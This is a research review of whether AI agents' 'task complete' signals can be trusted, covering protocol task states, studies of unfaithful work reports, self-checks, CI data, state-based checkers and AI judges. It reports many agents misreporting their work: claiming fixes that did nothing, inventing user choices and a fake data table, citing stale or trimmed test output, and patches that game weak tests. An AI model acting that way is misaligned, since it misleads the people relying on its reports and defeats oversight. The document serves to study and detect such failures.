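| An opened pull request | The agent, or the developer using it | The project's CI and reviewers, if it has them |

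The "task complete" command exists because the program running an agent needs a signal to stop. An agent can issue the command when its work is wrong, so the command doesn't show that the task succeeded.

A ticked list is the easiest to mistake for a CI result. An agent can put this line in a pull request, and GitHub will display it with a tick:

```
- [x] Unit tests pass
```

The agent only had to type an x between two brackets. A pull request is the only signal in the table that normally triggers an outside check, but opening one is a weak claim that the task is finished, since developers often open one to find out whether the tests pass.

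### What "completed" means in two protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI models to tools such as databases and web browsers. Some tools take minutes to answer. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, explains that the July 2026 version of MCP has an official extension for these tools, which lets a client check a task's state until the task ends. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines five states: working, input required, completed, failed and cancelled. The server that runs the tool sets the task's state.

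Suppose an agent asks a tool to back up a database, and the backup fails. In shortened form, the server might answer:

```json
{
  "status": "completed",
  "result": {
    "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Disk full"}],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

This is correct under the current rules of the Model Context Protocol. A task is "completed" once the tool has returned a result, even an error, and "failed" is only for errors in the protocol's own exchange of messages. A program that reads the status and ignores `isError` will therefore treat the backup as made. The previous version of the protocol classed the same case as "failed", so a program written for that version could start treating failures as successes after an update.

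Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent delegate a whole task to another, perhaps at a different company. The delegating agent can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plan. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, lists nine task states, of which four are final: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines the completed state as meaning that a task "has finished successfully", which is a stronger definition than MCP's. But in the sample code that Ghumare reproduces, the program waits for the agent's result, passes it on and immediately sends the completed state with the text "Done!", without examining the result. A developer could add a check, but A2A itself checks only the messages. For example, it treats a status update that arrives before its task as an error.

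Both protocols therefore let programs reliably detect that work has stopped, but they depend on whoever sets the state to judge whether the work is right.

### A fix that did nothing

The database repair in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* , mentioned earlier, shows how an agent can make a real change and still report it wrongly. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the missing tables, and reported that they would now exist before the rest of the program looked for them. The commands for creating the tables had comments above them, roughly like this:

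```sql
-- Table of users
CREATE TABLE users (id INTEGER, name TEXT);
```

The routine divided the commands into chunks and discarded any that began with a comment. All of them did, so it created nothing. The agent found the mistake only after the user restarted the server, got the same errors and complained. It had inferred the result from its edit instead of listing the tables after a restart, which would have taken seconds.

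Of the study's 339 disputed claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved. In 110 claims, part of the work was missing. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. In another 71, the work failed under a condition it was meant to cover. In one of these, an agent raised a search service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again, but the web page still requested 100 each time.

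In 56 claims, including the one about the database, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. Two claims had more than one of these faults. For example, one agent tested a plugin in isolation with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and reported that it should now start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

Users sent a mean of 4.3 further messages (median 3) to resolve a disputed claim, and the agents' recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes (median 5.6). These figures leave out the time people spent reading and typing. They include the work of finishing what the agent had neglected, which somebody would have had to do even if the agent had reported it honestly.

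### How many reports contain a false claim?

The researchers couldn't use disputed claims to estimate how often reports are wrong, so they drew a separate random sample from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. They took one report per session and compared its claims with the record of what the agent had done. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support, and 100 of those contained more than one.

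The figure includes unfaithful claims about details, such as a wrong file count or a mistaken explanation of a bug, in reports on work that is otherwise complete, so it isn't the share of tasks that agents falsely reported as finished. In one case, the agent said that a list had "infinite scroll", when users had to click a "Load more" button. The researchers also caution that the figure describes only their sample. The developers in SWE-chat chose to have their sessions logged and worked in public repositories, so they may not resemble a typical company's staff.

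The study also tested whether a program can find these claims. Its detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, compares each claim with the agent's record and looks for the patterns found in the disputed cases. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it found any unfaithful claims.

They scored both with macro-F1. For each class of claim, faithful and unfaithful, F1 combines precision (the share of the program's verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of that class it finds):

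```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
macro-F1 = (F1 for faithful + F1 for unfaithful) / 2
```

The detector's F1 score was 88.91% on unfaithful claims and 97.21% on faithful ones, for a macro-F1 of 93.06%. The baseline's macro-F1 was 80.42%. By calculation from the published precision and recall, about 480 of the 2,356 claims in this test, or one in five, were unfaithful. The detector missed about 60 of them and raised about 40 false alarms. The baseline missed about 195 and raised nearly 80.

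That is a large improvement from better instructions. But the detector was scored against the researchers' own labels and may share their blind spots. It also reads the record without running the program. If an agent's test was too weak to expose a bug, the record still supports the claim that the test passed, even though the bug remains.

### Why one study found 37% and another 1.8%

In August 2026, the AI research organization Transluce reported a far lower figure, finding severe overselling in 1.8% of about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own use of coding agents.

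The difference in units doesn't explain the gap. Transluce counted sessions and judged each one by its worst moment. A long session can contain many reports, any of which could oversell the work, so this method should have produced a higher rate than checking one report per session.

The definitions explain some of the difference. Transluce counted a statement as overselling only if it would mislead a reasonable user and the agent could easily have given an accurate account. The study of unfaithful reports had no such conditions, so it also counted honest mistakes that the agent could have discovered only with more work.

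The threshold probably matters most. To count as severe, the overselling had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use. A second model then argued against each severe verdict, and doubtful cases didn't count. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask the user a series of questions, but its broken question tool returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen the link. Transluce called that overselling, but not severe, while the other study would probably have counted both cases.

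Rates of 37% and 1.8% can therefore both be true of similar conversations. The 37% rate is the better guide to whether somebody should check a report before relying on its details. The 1.8% rate is closer to how often an agent seriously misleads its user, and a team that runs 50 sessions a day would encounter nearly one severe case a day at that rate. Both figures also depend on how written records were judged, and Transluce used AI models for most of that judging.

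### Can agents trust their own checks?

Agents could avoid many false reports by testing their work before they say it is finished. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works for agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1.

An agent keeps changing its work, so its final result doesn't show whether an earlier check was right. The researchers first used three AI judges to find the moment when each agent had a complete solution. They then repeated the agent's commands up to that moment on a fresh machine and ran the benchmark's official tests to compare the official result with the result of the agent's own check.

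The agents checked their first complete solution 99.53% of the time, although nothing in their standard instructions told them to. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and when a check found no error, the solution was right only 51.52% of the time.

That last figure partly reflects how often the first attempt was wrong. Out of 100 first solutions, on average about 32 were right and 68 wrong. The agents' checks passed about 29 of the right ones and 26 of the wrong ones, so about 53% of the solutions they passed were right. The published average is slightly lower because the researchers calculated each model's percentage first. If 80 of the 100 solutions had been right, checks with the same error rates would have passed 72 right solutions and eight wrong ones, and 90% of the passed solutions would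 have been right.

| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions caught | "No error" result correct | Caught errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 caught a smaller share of its mistakes than the much weaker Qwen model, probably because fewer of them were obvious. Its "no error" results were still more than twice as reliable, because more of its initial answers were right. Newer models have since replaced all of these at the top of the rankings. A higher rate of correct first solutions should make their "no error" results more trustworthy, even if they are no better at finding their own errors.

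These percentages describe each agent's first complete solution, not the accuracy of its closing message. Many agents then repaired that solution, which raised the average success rate from 32% to 57%. Not every failed run ended in a false claim, since an agent can run out of time before making one. The AI judges are another source of error. On 20 runs that people had labelled, they got the whole sequence of events right 77% to 87% of the time.

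A check is more useful if the agent didn't write it. In one task, an agent had to complete a proof that n + m equals m + n. A proof checker rejected its first attempt and identified the faulty line, and the agent's second attempt passed. If the agent writes the test itself, it can build the same misunderstanding into both the test and the program, as in the example of the shop's delivery charge.

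Training can improve self-checking. Luo and colleagues had a weaker model produce solutions and a stronger one check and repair them, then trained the weaker model on those checks and repairs. The success rate of the weaker model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 46% to 63%. Training it on complete solutions by the stronger model raised the rate only to 55%, possibly because it never practised on the kind of mistakes it makes itself.

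### What CI shows about agents' pull requests

Continuous integration (CI) checks an agent's work without relying on the agent's own report. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) collected 99,930 runs of GitHub's automated workflows on pull requests by five coding agents. About 75% of the runs succeeded.

An agent could raise that figure by weakening the checks, such as by exempting a failing job. Agents seldom changed the files that control CI. These files accounted for about 1.1% of all file changes, and about 7% of pull requests changed them. Ghaleb's headline figure of 3.25% of file changes covers all YAML files, and CI configuration made up about a third of those changes. Runs succeeded at almost the same rate whether the pull request changed the CI configuration (75.59%) or not (74.87%), so there is no sign that agents widely loosened the checks. The success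 rate can't rule this out, though, because repairing a check and disabling it can both make a run pass.

The success rate also depends heavily on which runs a researcher includes. Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows*, started from the same collection of pull requests but kept only 61,837 runs that the agents had triggered and that ended in success or failure. OpenAI's Codex had the highest success rate of the five agents, 94%, but on just 180 runs. In Ghaleb's data it had the lowest, 64%. Because the results conflict, neither ranking is strong evidence of how reliable the agents are. Projects also differ in how strict their checks are, and each agent worked on a different mix of projects. The pull requests date from 2025 or earlier, before the current models.

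Developers don't always wait for a green build. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, looked at 6,337 merged pull requests where the developer who had given the agent the task also merged the result. They compared core developers, roughly the most active fifth, with everyone else:

| Checks when merged | Core developers | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one check without a "success" | 16.5% | 20.0% |
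| No checks at all | 11.2% | 19.1% |

The first row probably exaggerates how often people ignored a real failure. The researchers counted any result other than "success" as a failure, including "skipped" and "neutral", which GitHub accepts even for required checks. The published categories also add up to only about 80% of the pull requests. Still, a merge doesn't prove that an agent's work passed its tests, and some of these pull requests had no test result.

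### Why a failed run isn't a false claim

It is tempting to conclude that agents were wrong about a quarter of the time because a quarter of the runs failed. But a workflow run tests code, and a claim can be true or false whatever the code does:

| Agent's message | CI result | Is the message false? |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a first draft" | Tests fail | No |
| "I couldn't run the Windows tests" | Windows tests fail | No |
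| "All tests pass on my machine" | Package registry is down | Not necessarily |
| "All tests now pass" | The same tests fail again | Yes, unless they are flaky |
| "The fix is in the pull request" | Tests pass, but on code without the fix | Yes |

The last row resembles a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, in which an agent said its fix was already on a pull request. That pull request had been merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. A green result there would have been accurate for the old code but would not have been evidence that the fix was included.

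Counting runs is also misleading because the pull requests Ghaleb studied had about three runs each. If an agent's first two attempts fail and the third passes, two thirds of its runs have failed, but if it then reports that the task is finished, that report can be true.

A false claim can be detected by comparing it with a result for the same version of the code. Cynthia and colleagues describe a developer who asked GitHub's Copilot to convert a set of user interface tests. When the developer told Copilot that CI had failed, it changed the code and replied that "all tests are now passing", but CI failed again. After more attempts Copilot got the tests to pass, and the developer merged the work with two other checks still failing. The workflow data would show a few failures and a merge, but the false statement appears only in the conversation, so a study of agents' accuracy has to collect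 both.

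## How can completion be checked when a task has no test suite?

A pull request may be checked against tests built up over ten years, but many of the jobs that people give agents have no existing tests. Cancelling a booking, writing a report or configuring a service is often a new task that may never recur, so a person or another AI model has to write a check just for that task.

### Looking in the database

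Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel booking B17, and the agent replies that it has done so. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, use a case like this to explain why a check should examine the resulting state. An agent can write that a booking is cancelled without cancelling it, and only the database shows whether it did. A simple check could compare the bookings before and after the agent's work:

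```python
def booking_cancelled(before, after):
    others_before = {k: v for k, v in before.items() if k != "B17"}
    others_after = {k: v for k, v in after.items() if k != "B17"}
    return (before["B17"]["status"] == "confirmed"
            and after["B17"]["status"] == "cancelled"
            and others_after == others_before)
```

The function doesn't use the agent's message, so no wording can make the check pass. Without the first condition, an agent that did nothing would pass if somebody had already cancelled B17. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a method for generating practice tasks for agents, takes a similar precaution by running each check on the starting state and changing any target that is already met. An agent fails the last condition if it cancels everyone else's bookings too. On a live system, other customers would be changing their bookings at the same time, so the check would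 have to look only at the agent's changes.

State checks work badly when the right outcome is no change. If an airline's policy forbids a cancellation, the agent should refuse, but the database looks the same whether it refused or never answered. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in tau2-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks. They tested the official checks for 146 airline and banking tasks. On 23, an agent that did nothing would have received full marks. On another 33, the check accepted at least one attempt that skipped a step or got a detail slightly wrong.

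An agent can also leave the database in the right state and then mislead the customer, perhaps by promising a refund that the airline doesn't owe. *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents on everyday delegated tasks, therefore checks the final message separately from the final state. An AI model compares the message with one written by a person. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 92% of sampled cases, compared with 97.5% for a model that judged the database changes.

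### Success claims on failed tasks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing claims with the state they left behind. The first dataset covered 9,876 attempts at tau2-bench tasks by models from eight families, and 1,730 of those attempts failed. A program searched the closing messages of the failed attempts for claims of success and admissions of failure. The program's labels matched a person's in 91.5% of 200 sampled cases.

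Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and about 48% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the result, which may have exposed failures before the agent claimed success. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because the data include only one set of tasks with such a check.

These are shares of failed attempts, so they don't give the chance that a success claim is false. There were 616 false success claims and 8,146 successful attempts. If every successful attempt also ended in a success claim, about 7% of success claims were false. The true figure could be higher because some of the official airline checks accept wrong work.

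The second set came from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and music. Each agent records "success" or "fail" in a database field when it finishes. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed attempts that had a recorded status. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024 or earlier, so this rate is historical. Advani left out two agent designs in which the field showed only that the agent had stopped, because they always recorded "success" when they finished.

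### How Veritas writes a checker

People can write state checks by hand, but doing so for every new task is slow. Veritas has a coding agent write a checking program from the task and its starting environment. The coding agent sees no reference solution or attempts at the task, so it can't fit the check to an answer it has seen. *HERA* (2026) also sets its checking rules before an agent attempts the task, then tests them on incorrect and incomplete outcomes.

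Veritas's instructions begin with a list of the evidence that the checker will have when it runs. For a customer-service task, this is the conversation and the database before and after. Every check has to rest on something in the list. If the database can settle a requirement, nothing in the conversation can overrule it. If nothing on the list can settle a requirement, the coding agent must leave it unchecked instead of inventing a criterion. For the booking, these rules might give:

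| Requirement | Evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|
| B17 is cancelled | Database before and after | Compare the booking's status |
| The customer agreed to the cancellation fee first | Conversation | Find the agreement before the cancellation |
| The customer's bank has received the refund | None | Leave unchecked |

The finished checker returns only a pass or a fail, so somebody who sees the pass can't tell that it leaves out the refund.

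Veritas also supplies a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as banking, law and airline operations, along with nine principles for writing checks. For example, an attempt that does nothing must fail, and a correct attempt must pass even if it looks different from the expected one. For coding and terminal tasks, Veritas then tests the checker, and the coding agent gets one chance to rewrite the checker if it crashes or accepts work known to be wrong.

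One banking task shows the effect of ranking the database above the conversation. The agent was supposed to verify a customer's identity and record the verification. The researchers took a correct attempt and removed the recording step, but left the customer's date of birth in the conversation. An ordinary coding agent's checker found the date of birth and accepted the attempt. Veritas's checker looked for the record, didn't find it, and rejected the attempt.

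### Why checkers reject correct work

Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven ordinary coding agents, all running the same model, GLM-5.2. They measured agreement with the official checks using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They counted a missing verdict as an error.

| Tasks | Best of the seven | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service (tau2-bench) | 0.73 | 0.79 |
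| Bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal work (Terminal-Bench) | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Scientific computing (TB-Science) | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas came first on all four sets, but narrowly. Two runs of the same set-up differed by 0.08 on the customer-service tasks, as much as any lead in the table. With another model, GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's Codex did better than Veritas on the three sets that allowed a comparison. So the evidence for this particular method is modest.

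On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checkers erred mostly by rejecting correct work. They rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of incomplete or damaged ones, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. If 80 of 100 attempts were correct and the error rates stayed the same, the checkers would pass about 36 correct attempts and two wrong ones, so a pass would be right about 94% of the time. But they would also reject 44 correct attempts, which would make up most of the rejected work.

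*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance when 19 models wrote checkers for 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21% to 70% of correct solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of wrong ones. For the nine models with detailed records, checkers that rejected everything accounted for at least 88% of the wrongly rejected solutions. Some of the same researchers worked on Veritas, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

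In one of these cases, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker for a credit-card task and listed the tools an agent could use. The list left out a harmless look-up that the task allowed, so the checker rejected all nine correct solutions. The model had not confirmed that its checker would accept a complete solution. In other cases the model did confirm this, but only with solutions that relied on the same mistaken assumptions as the checker. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest testing a checker on several different valid solutions, although they haven't measured how much this helps.

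Checks written by people tend instead to be too lenient. Yin and colleagues had to discard 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the official checks counted skipped tests as passes.

### Letting a check end without a verdict

Some wrong verdicts come from forcing a checker to choose between pass and fail. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. After an agent stops, a second AI model works out the task's requirements, inspects files, databases and the screen, and marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. The second model can use the agent's closing message to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met. If the screen shows edited text, for instance, the second model may still have to read the file to see whether the agent saved the edit.

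The checker passes an attempt only if every essential requirement is met, fails it if any is unmet, and otherwise gives no verdict. On Android tasks, it decided 82% of cases and was right in 95% of those. It accepted 7.7% of failed attempts, half the rate of a model that judged only what the agent's record showed. Across three test environments, it rejected about 80% of agents' false completion reports. A company using such a checker would still need someone to review the undecided cases, which were 18% to 30% of the total.

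### AI judges and a misleading note

Instead of writing a checker, many teams ask an AI model whether the work is done. This works poorly if the model only reads the record of the attempt. Advani tested how well five such judges, all since replaced by newer models, could tell false successes from real ones. The best had an AUROC of 0.64, meaning it rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat confident language as a sign of completion.

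A simple program based on word patterns scored 0.83. The 10% of attempts it flagged as most suspicious included 72% of the false successes, but half of the flagged attempts were false alarms. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed both the program's and the judges' results in 20% to 25% of cases. Such a program can help people decide what to inspect first, but it can't establish that a task is complete.

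An earlier opinion can sway an AI judge even when the judge has tools to check the result. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four AI judges the record of each attempt and tools for investigating the result, such as running code, querying the database or searching the web. Each judge assessed an attempt three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with one added sentence that falsely attributed the opposite verdict to an expert. This sentence overturned between about 11% and 38% of a judge's correct verdicts.

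The direction of the note made a difference:

| Tasks | Correct rejections overturned by a claim of success | Correct acceptances overturned by a claim of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 34% | 61% |
| File organization | 18% | 50% |
| Web research | 14% | 53% |
| Terminal work | 5% | 28% |
| Bug fixes | 36% | 21% |

The first column is more worrying for completion signals. In one database task, an agent was supposed to analyse the records of about 300,000 employees, but it made up a table of 12 and analysed that instead. When the judge had no note saying that an expert had found the work complete, it counted the real records and rated the work 25% complete. With the note, it made 11 checks instead of 30. It still found the invented data, but classed it as a minor concern and rated the work 95% complete.

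That judge stopped investigating too soon. More often, the two Claude models in the study investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. A panel of AI models classified 67% of one model's harmful changes and 75% of the other's this way, so telling these judges to look harder would probably not help much.

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best was a single line warning the judge that any earlier verdict might be unreliable and telling it to reach its own conclusion. This cut the share of correct verdicts that the false note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected from 30% to 12%. A checklist that made the judge cite evidence for each requirement reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned only to 16%. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what the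 false note would look like, so it may work less well against other kinds of influence.

The study's notes were presented as an expert's, and an agent's own "done" may influence a judge less. The effect was roughly half as large when the researchers placed the sentence among the agent's messages. A team could avoid the problem by hiding the agent's closing message from the judge. Advani tried this with five judges that only read the record, and four improved slightly.

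### What remains hard to check

A program can check that a report has ten pages and that its figures match a spreadsheet, but people have to judge whether its argument is persuasive, and they may disagree. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), two people rated agents' work on about 100 web tasks. They agreed less about how well an agent had gone about a task than about whether it had succeeded, which the paper attributes to the first question being more subjective. More checking won't settle such a disagreement, so the person who asked for the report may have to decide.

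Some of a task's effects appear only after the agent stops. A refund may take five days to arrive, and a new setting may work only until the server restarts. A check made when the agent stops can confirm that it requested the refund or saved the setting, but somebody has to check later whether the refund arrived and the setting survived a restart.

Some tasks have answers that the checker can't work out. One Terminal-Bench task, for example, asks for the positions of an unnamed feature in six protein sequences. Two ordinary coding agents built guessed answers into their checkers, which then rejected the correct solution. Veritas's checkers tested only whether the answer had the right form and pointed to the right kind of amino acid. They made no mistakes in the comparison, but every wrong answer there was missing or damaged, and a list of wrong positions that met both conditions could have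 passed.

A checker can be wrong because a requirement was never stated. In one airline task, a passenger with silver membership books a basic-economy seat and wants to use all her free baggage allowance. The airline's policy gives her one bag, but the coding agent writing the checker couldn't see the policy. One agent looked at existing basic-economy bookings, found no bags and concluded that the allowance was zero, so its checker rejected a correct booking. With Veritas's library, the same agent found that silver members get two free bags in ordinary economy. It still had to guess that basic economy allows one fewer, which was correct.

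Without the library, Veritas's agreement with the official checks on customer-service tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.47. But more rules don't always help. With the library but without the principles for writing checks, agreement was 0.25, lower than the 0.56 for the same coding agent without any of Veritas's additions, because the checkers rejected more correct work. A library also contains only written rules. If a customer wants to keep a particular seat but never mentions it, neither the agent nor the checker has that information.

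## Which features of build indicators would carry over to agent completion signals?

Even on a project with years of tests, a patch can pass every check without doing what somebody asked for. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) documents such a case in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The case is useful for evaluating any proposed completion signal because the patch passed despite several safeguards that CI made standard: a separate program ran the tests, it ran them on the final version of the code, and the agent hadn't changed the tests.

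### A flush that did nothing

Programs often hold their output in memory and send it on in batches. Calling `flush()` sends whatever is waiting, so that a message such as "Working..." appears before a long job instead of after it. Django's commands print through a wrapper object, and calling `flush()` on the wrapper had no effect on the real output underneath. The task was to make it work. In simplified form, the official test does this:

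```python
out.write("Working...")
out.flush()
out.write("OK")
assert real_flush.called
```

The last line checks only that something flushed the real output at least once. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, left the wrapper's `flush()` unchanged and made `write()` flush the output every time, so the two writes satisfied the assertion. The patch also passed the other official tests that Gao had selected, and the model reported a fix.

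Gao then traced where the flushes came from. With Django's own fix, one came from the line that calls `out.flush()`, but with Qwen's patch none did. When Gao cleared the count of earlier flushes just before that line, Qwen's patch failed. The patch also caused an error when writing to outputs that accept text but have no `flush()`, which had worked before. Devstral Small 2, another small model, repaired the wrapper properly, but the official test gave both patches the same result, failing before the change and passing after it.

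Someone who only wanted "Working..." to appear promptly might not have noticed a problem, since every write now flushed. The new error is harder to excuse. The test was also weaker than it looks. With a correct patch, it passes even if someone deletes the `out.flush()` call, apparently because Python flushes the output when it discards the wrapper.

### Features that researchers have tested with agents

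CI results come from a server, which exposes mistakes that the author's own computer can hide. Agents need more separation than that, because an agent often invents the check as well as doing the work. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of all 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 failed in one set-up on Terminal-Bench 4. In 35 of them, the agent ended with a closing report, and each time it said it had verified every requirement.

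In one of these tasks, the agent had to design a small game console whose video output matched a reference picture exactly. The agent didn't have the reference, so it built its own model of the console and compared the design's output with the model's. It repaired real faults until few differences remained, then eliminated the rest by comparing frame 40 from the console with frame 60 from the model. The program running the agent prompted it to check again. The agent spent seven more turns on the same comparison and again reported a perfect match, but the official check found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

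A separate checker can improve an agent's work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to seven coding models. In four of them, a second model called a critic ran its own tests and sent its findings back for repair, but was not allowed to change the work itself. Average success rose by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern for log files, tested it and declared it finished. The critic tried a line with the date before the IP address, which the pattern missed, and the agent then fixed the pattern. These gains are only indirect evidence that the critic's verdict would make a reliable completion signal, since the critic can also be wrong.

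The worker also shouldn't be able to change the requirements. In CI, a developer who loosens a test usually does so where reviewers can see it. That protection disappears if nobody reviews an agent's changes before they take effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a review gate that reads its rules from the project's existing code, so a proposed change can't relax the rules that apply to it. If the rules are missing there, the gate fails instead of running without any. Making the tests read-only, as *ImpossibleBench* did, is simpler, but an agent can still special-case the answers or redefine equality in the program under test.

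Hidden tests nearly ended the cheating in that study, but the console task shows why the agent still needs to know what is required. A sensible compromise is to give it the full written requirement and some of the tests while hiding the rest, as *SpecBench* did. Ordinary CI doesn't hide tests in this way, since colleagues can normally read all of them. Hidden tests also become less effective if an agent can resubmit after every failure, because it gradually learns what they check. A team would therefore have to limit attempts or replace the tests. The benefit of hiding tests has been measured, but this advice about attempts is an inference.

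### Features that rest mainly on experience with CI

GitHub attaches each status to one commit, so a result for one person's change doesn't carry over to another's. Agents need the same rule because they can run the tests, tidy a few lines and then report the earlier pass. Under Jarmak's version of the rule, even a small change to the work means it no longer counts as passed. *ADF-EA* (2026), a proposed system for checking agents' actions, keeps cancelled results as history but stops counting them. A test of old code doesn't cover new code, but without figures on how often agents report stale passes, the size of the benefit is unclear. The rule is harder to apply outside code. A booking database may change every minute, so a result there needs a time and the IDs of the bookings it covers.

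An "unknown" result should never count as a pass. In another Django task that Gao studied, Devstral changed a function that the test program needed to start, and the new code used a name it hadn't imported. The test program crashed before it reached either of the two requested tests, so both results were unknown, but Devstral reported a fix. When Gao used the original function for startup and Devstral's version for the tests, both tests failed.

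Jarmak recommends repeating the check after an unknown result instead of rejecting the work, because a crashed server is not evidence about the code. That is right for a server fault, but the Django patch caused its own crash, so repeating the check would have led to another. After two or three unknowns in a row, somebody should look. This takes people's time, as it did with the checker for phone and computer tasks. The support for the rule comes from CI and from examples like this one, not from a trial of gates with and without it.

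Every result should also link to the raw evidence, as GitHub recommends for its statuses. For agents, the link must lead to the checking program's own output, not to a selection made by the agent. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that cut the output of a linter, a program that looks for suspicious code, down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms". That line shows the linter ran but not what it found.

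A log of actions can be just as misleading. In *AgentSWE* (2026), an agent built by another agent reported that it had applied a change to a workspace exactly once, but the workspace's records showed no change and a file was still missing. The evidence for work outside code should therefore include a new check of the result itself.

CI does little to show what a check left out. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) argues that any record of a decision should state what its status doesn't establish, because people read "accepted" as "true". Two findings suggest that asking an agent about gaps would help. *Truthgate* (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on programming puzzles that no honest solution could pass. The models disclosed every cheat when asked about it, but almost none without being asked. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and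 none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

A completion record could therefore include a direct question for the agent, such as whether its code treats any test input as a special case. An admission deserves more trust than a claim of success. But neither study tested such a field, and agents may answer less candidly once an admission means they fail.

### What a false-pass rate should measure

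CI badges have never come with an error rate, and a completion signal needs one because agents can submit so much work. Suppose agents finish 100 tasks, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly, and a gate accepts 72 of the correct results and 5 of the wrong ones:

```
share of accepted work that is wrong  = 5 / 77 ≈ 6.5%
share of wrong work that gets through = 5 / 20 = 25%
share of correct work rejected        = 8 / 80 = 10%
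```

Someone deciding whether to rely on an accepted result needs the 6.5% figure. That figure falls as agents improve, even if the gate stays the same, so a team comparing gates needs the 25% and 10% figures. A gate could avoid all false passes by rejecting everything. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) guards against this by counting proper refusals separately from completed tasks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends reporting the wrong patches caught, the correct ones kept, the cases left unresolved and the resources used for checking together.

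Measuring these rates takes work because somebody has to find the false passes first. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a method in which researchers used models from two families to look for faults in patches that had passed. They confirmed a false pass only with a counterexample, a case in which the patch visibly went wrong, and turned these counterexamples into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. But when two of the researchers rechecked 15 supposed false passes without seeing the verdicts, one agreed that 10 were wrong and the other agreed that 12 were. A published rate should therefore come with a margin of error. No one has tested whether publishing the rate would change how people use the signal.

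### A completion record for the flush task

A record for Qwen's patch might look like this, with invented identifiers:

```yaml
requirement: flush() on the wrapper flushes the real output
requirement_set_by: the project, before work began
version: 3fa9c1d7
issued_by: CI server
attempts: 1
official_tests: pass
held_out_flush_test: fail
evidence: logs/3fa9c1d7/
not_checked: outputs that accept text but cannot flush
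false_pass_rate: unknown
status: rejected
```

| Field | Would it have exposed the fault? |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Only if somebody compared it closely with the test |
| Who set the requirement | No, the agent hadn't changed it |
| Version | No, the tests ran on the submitted code |
| Issuer | No, any server would have got the same pass |
| Attempts | No |
| Official tests | No |
| Held-out flush test | Yes |
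| Evidence | Only if it showed which line caused each flush |
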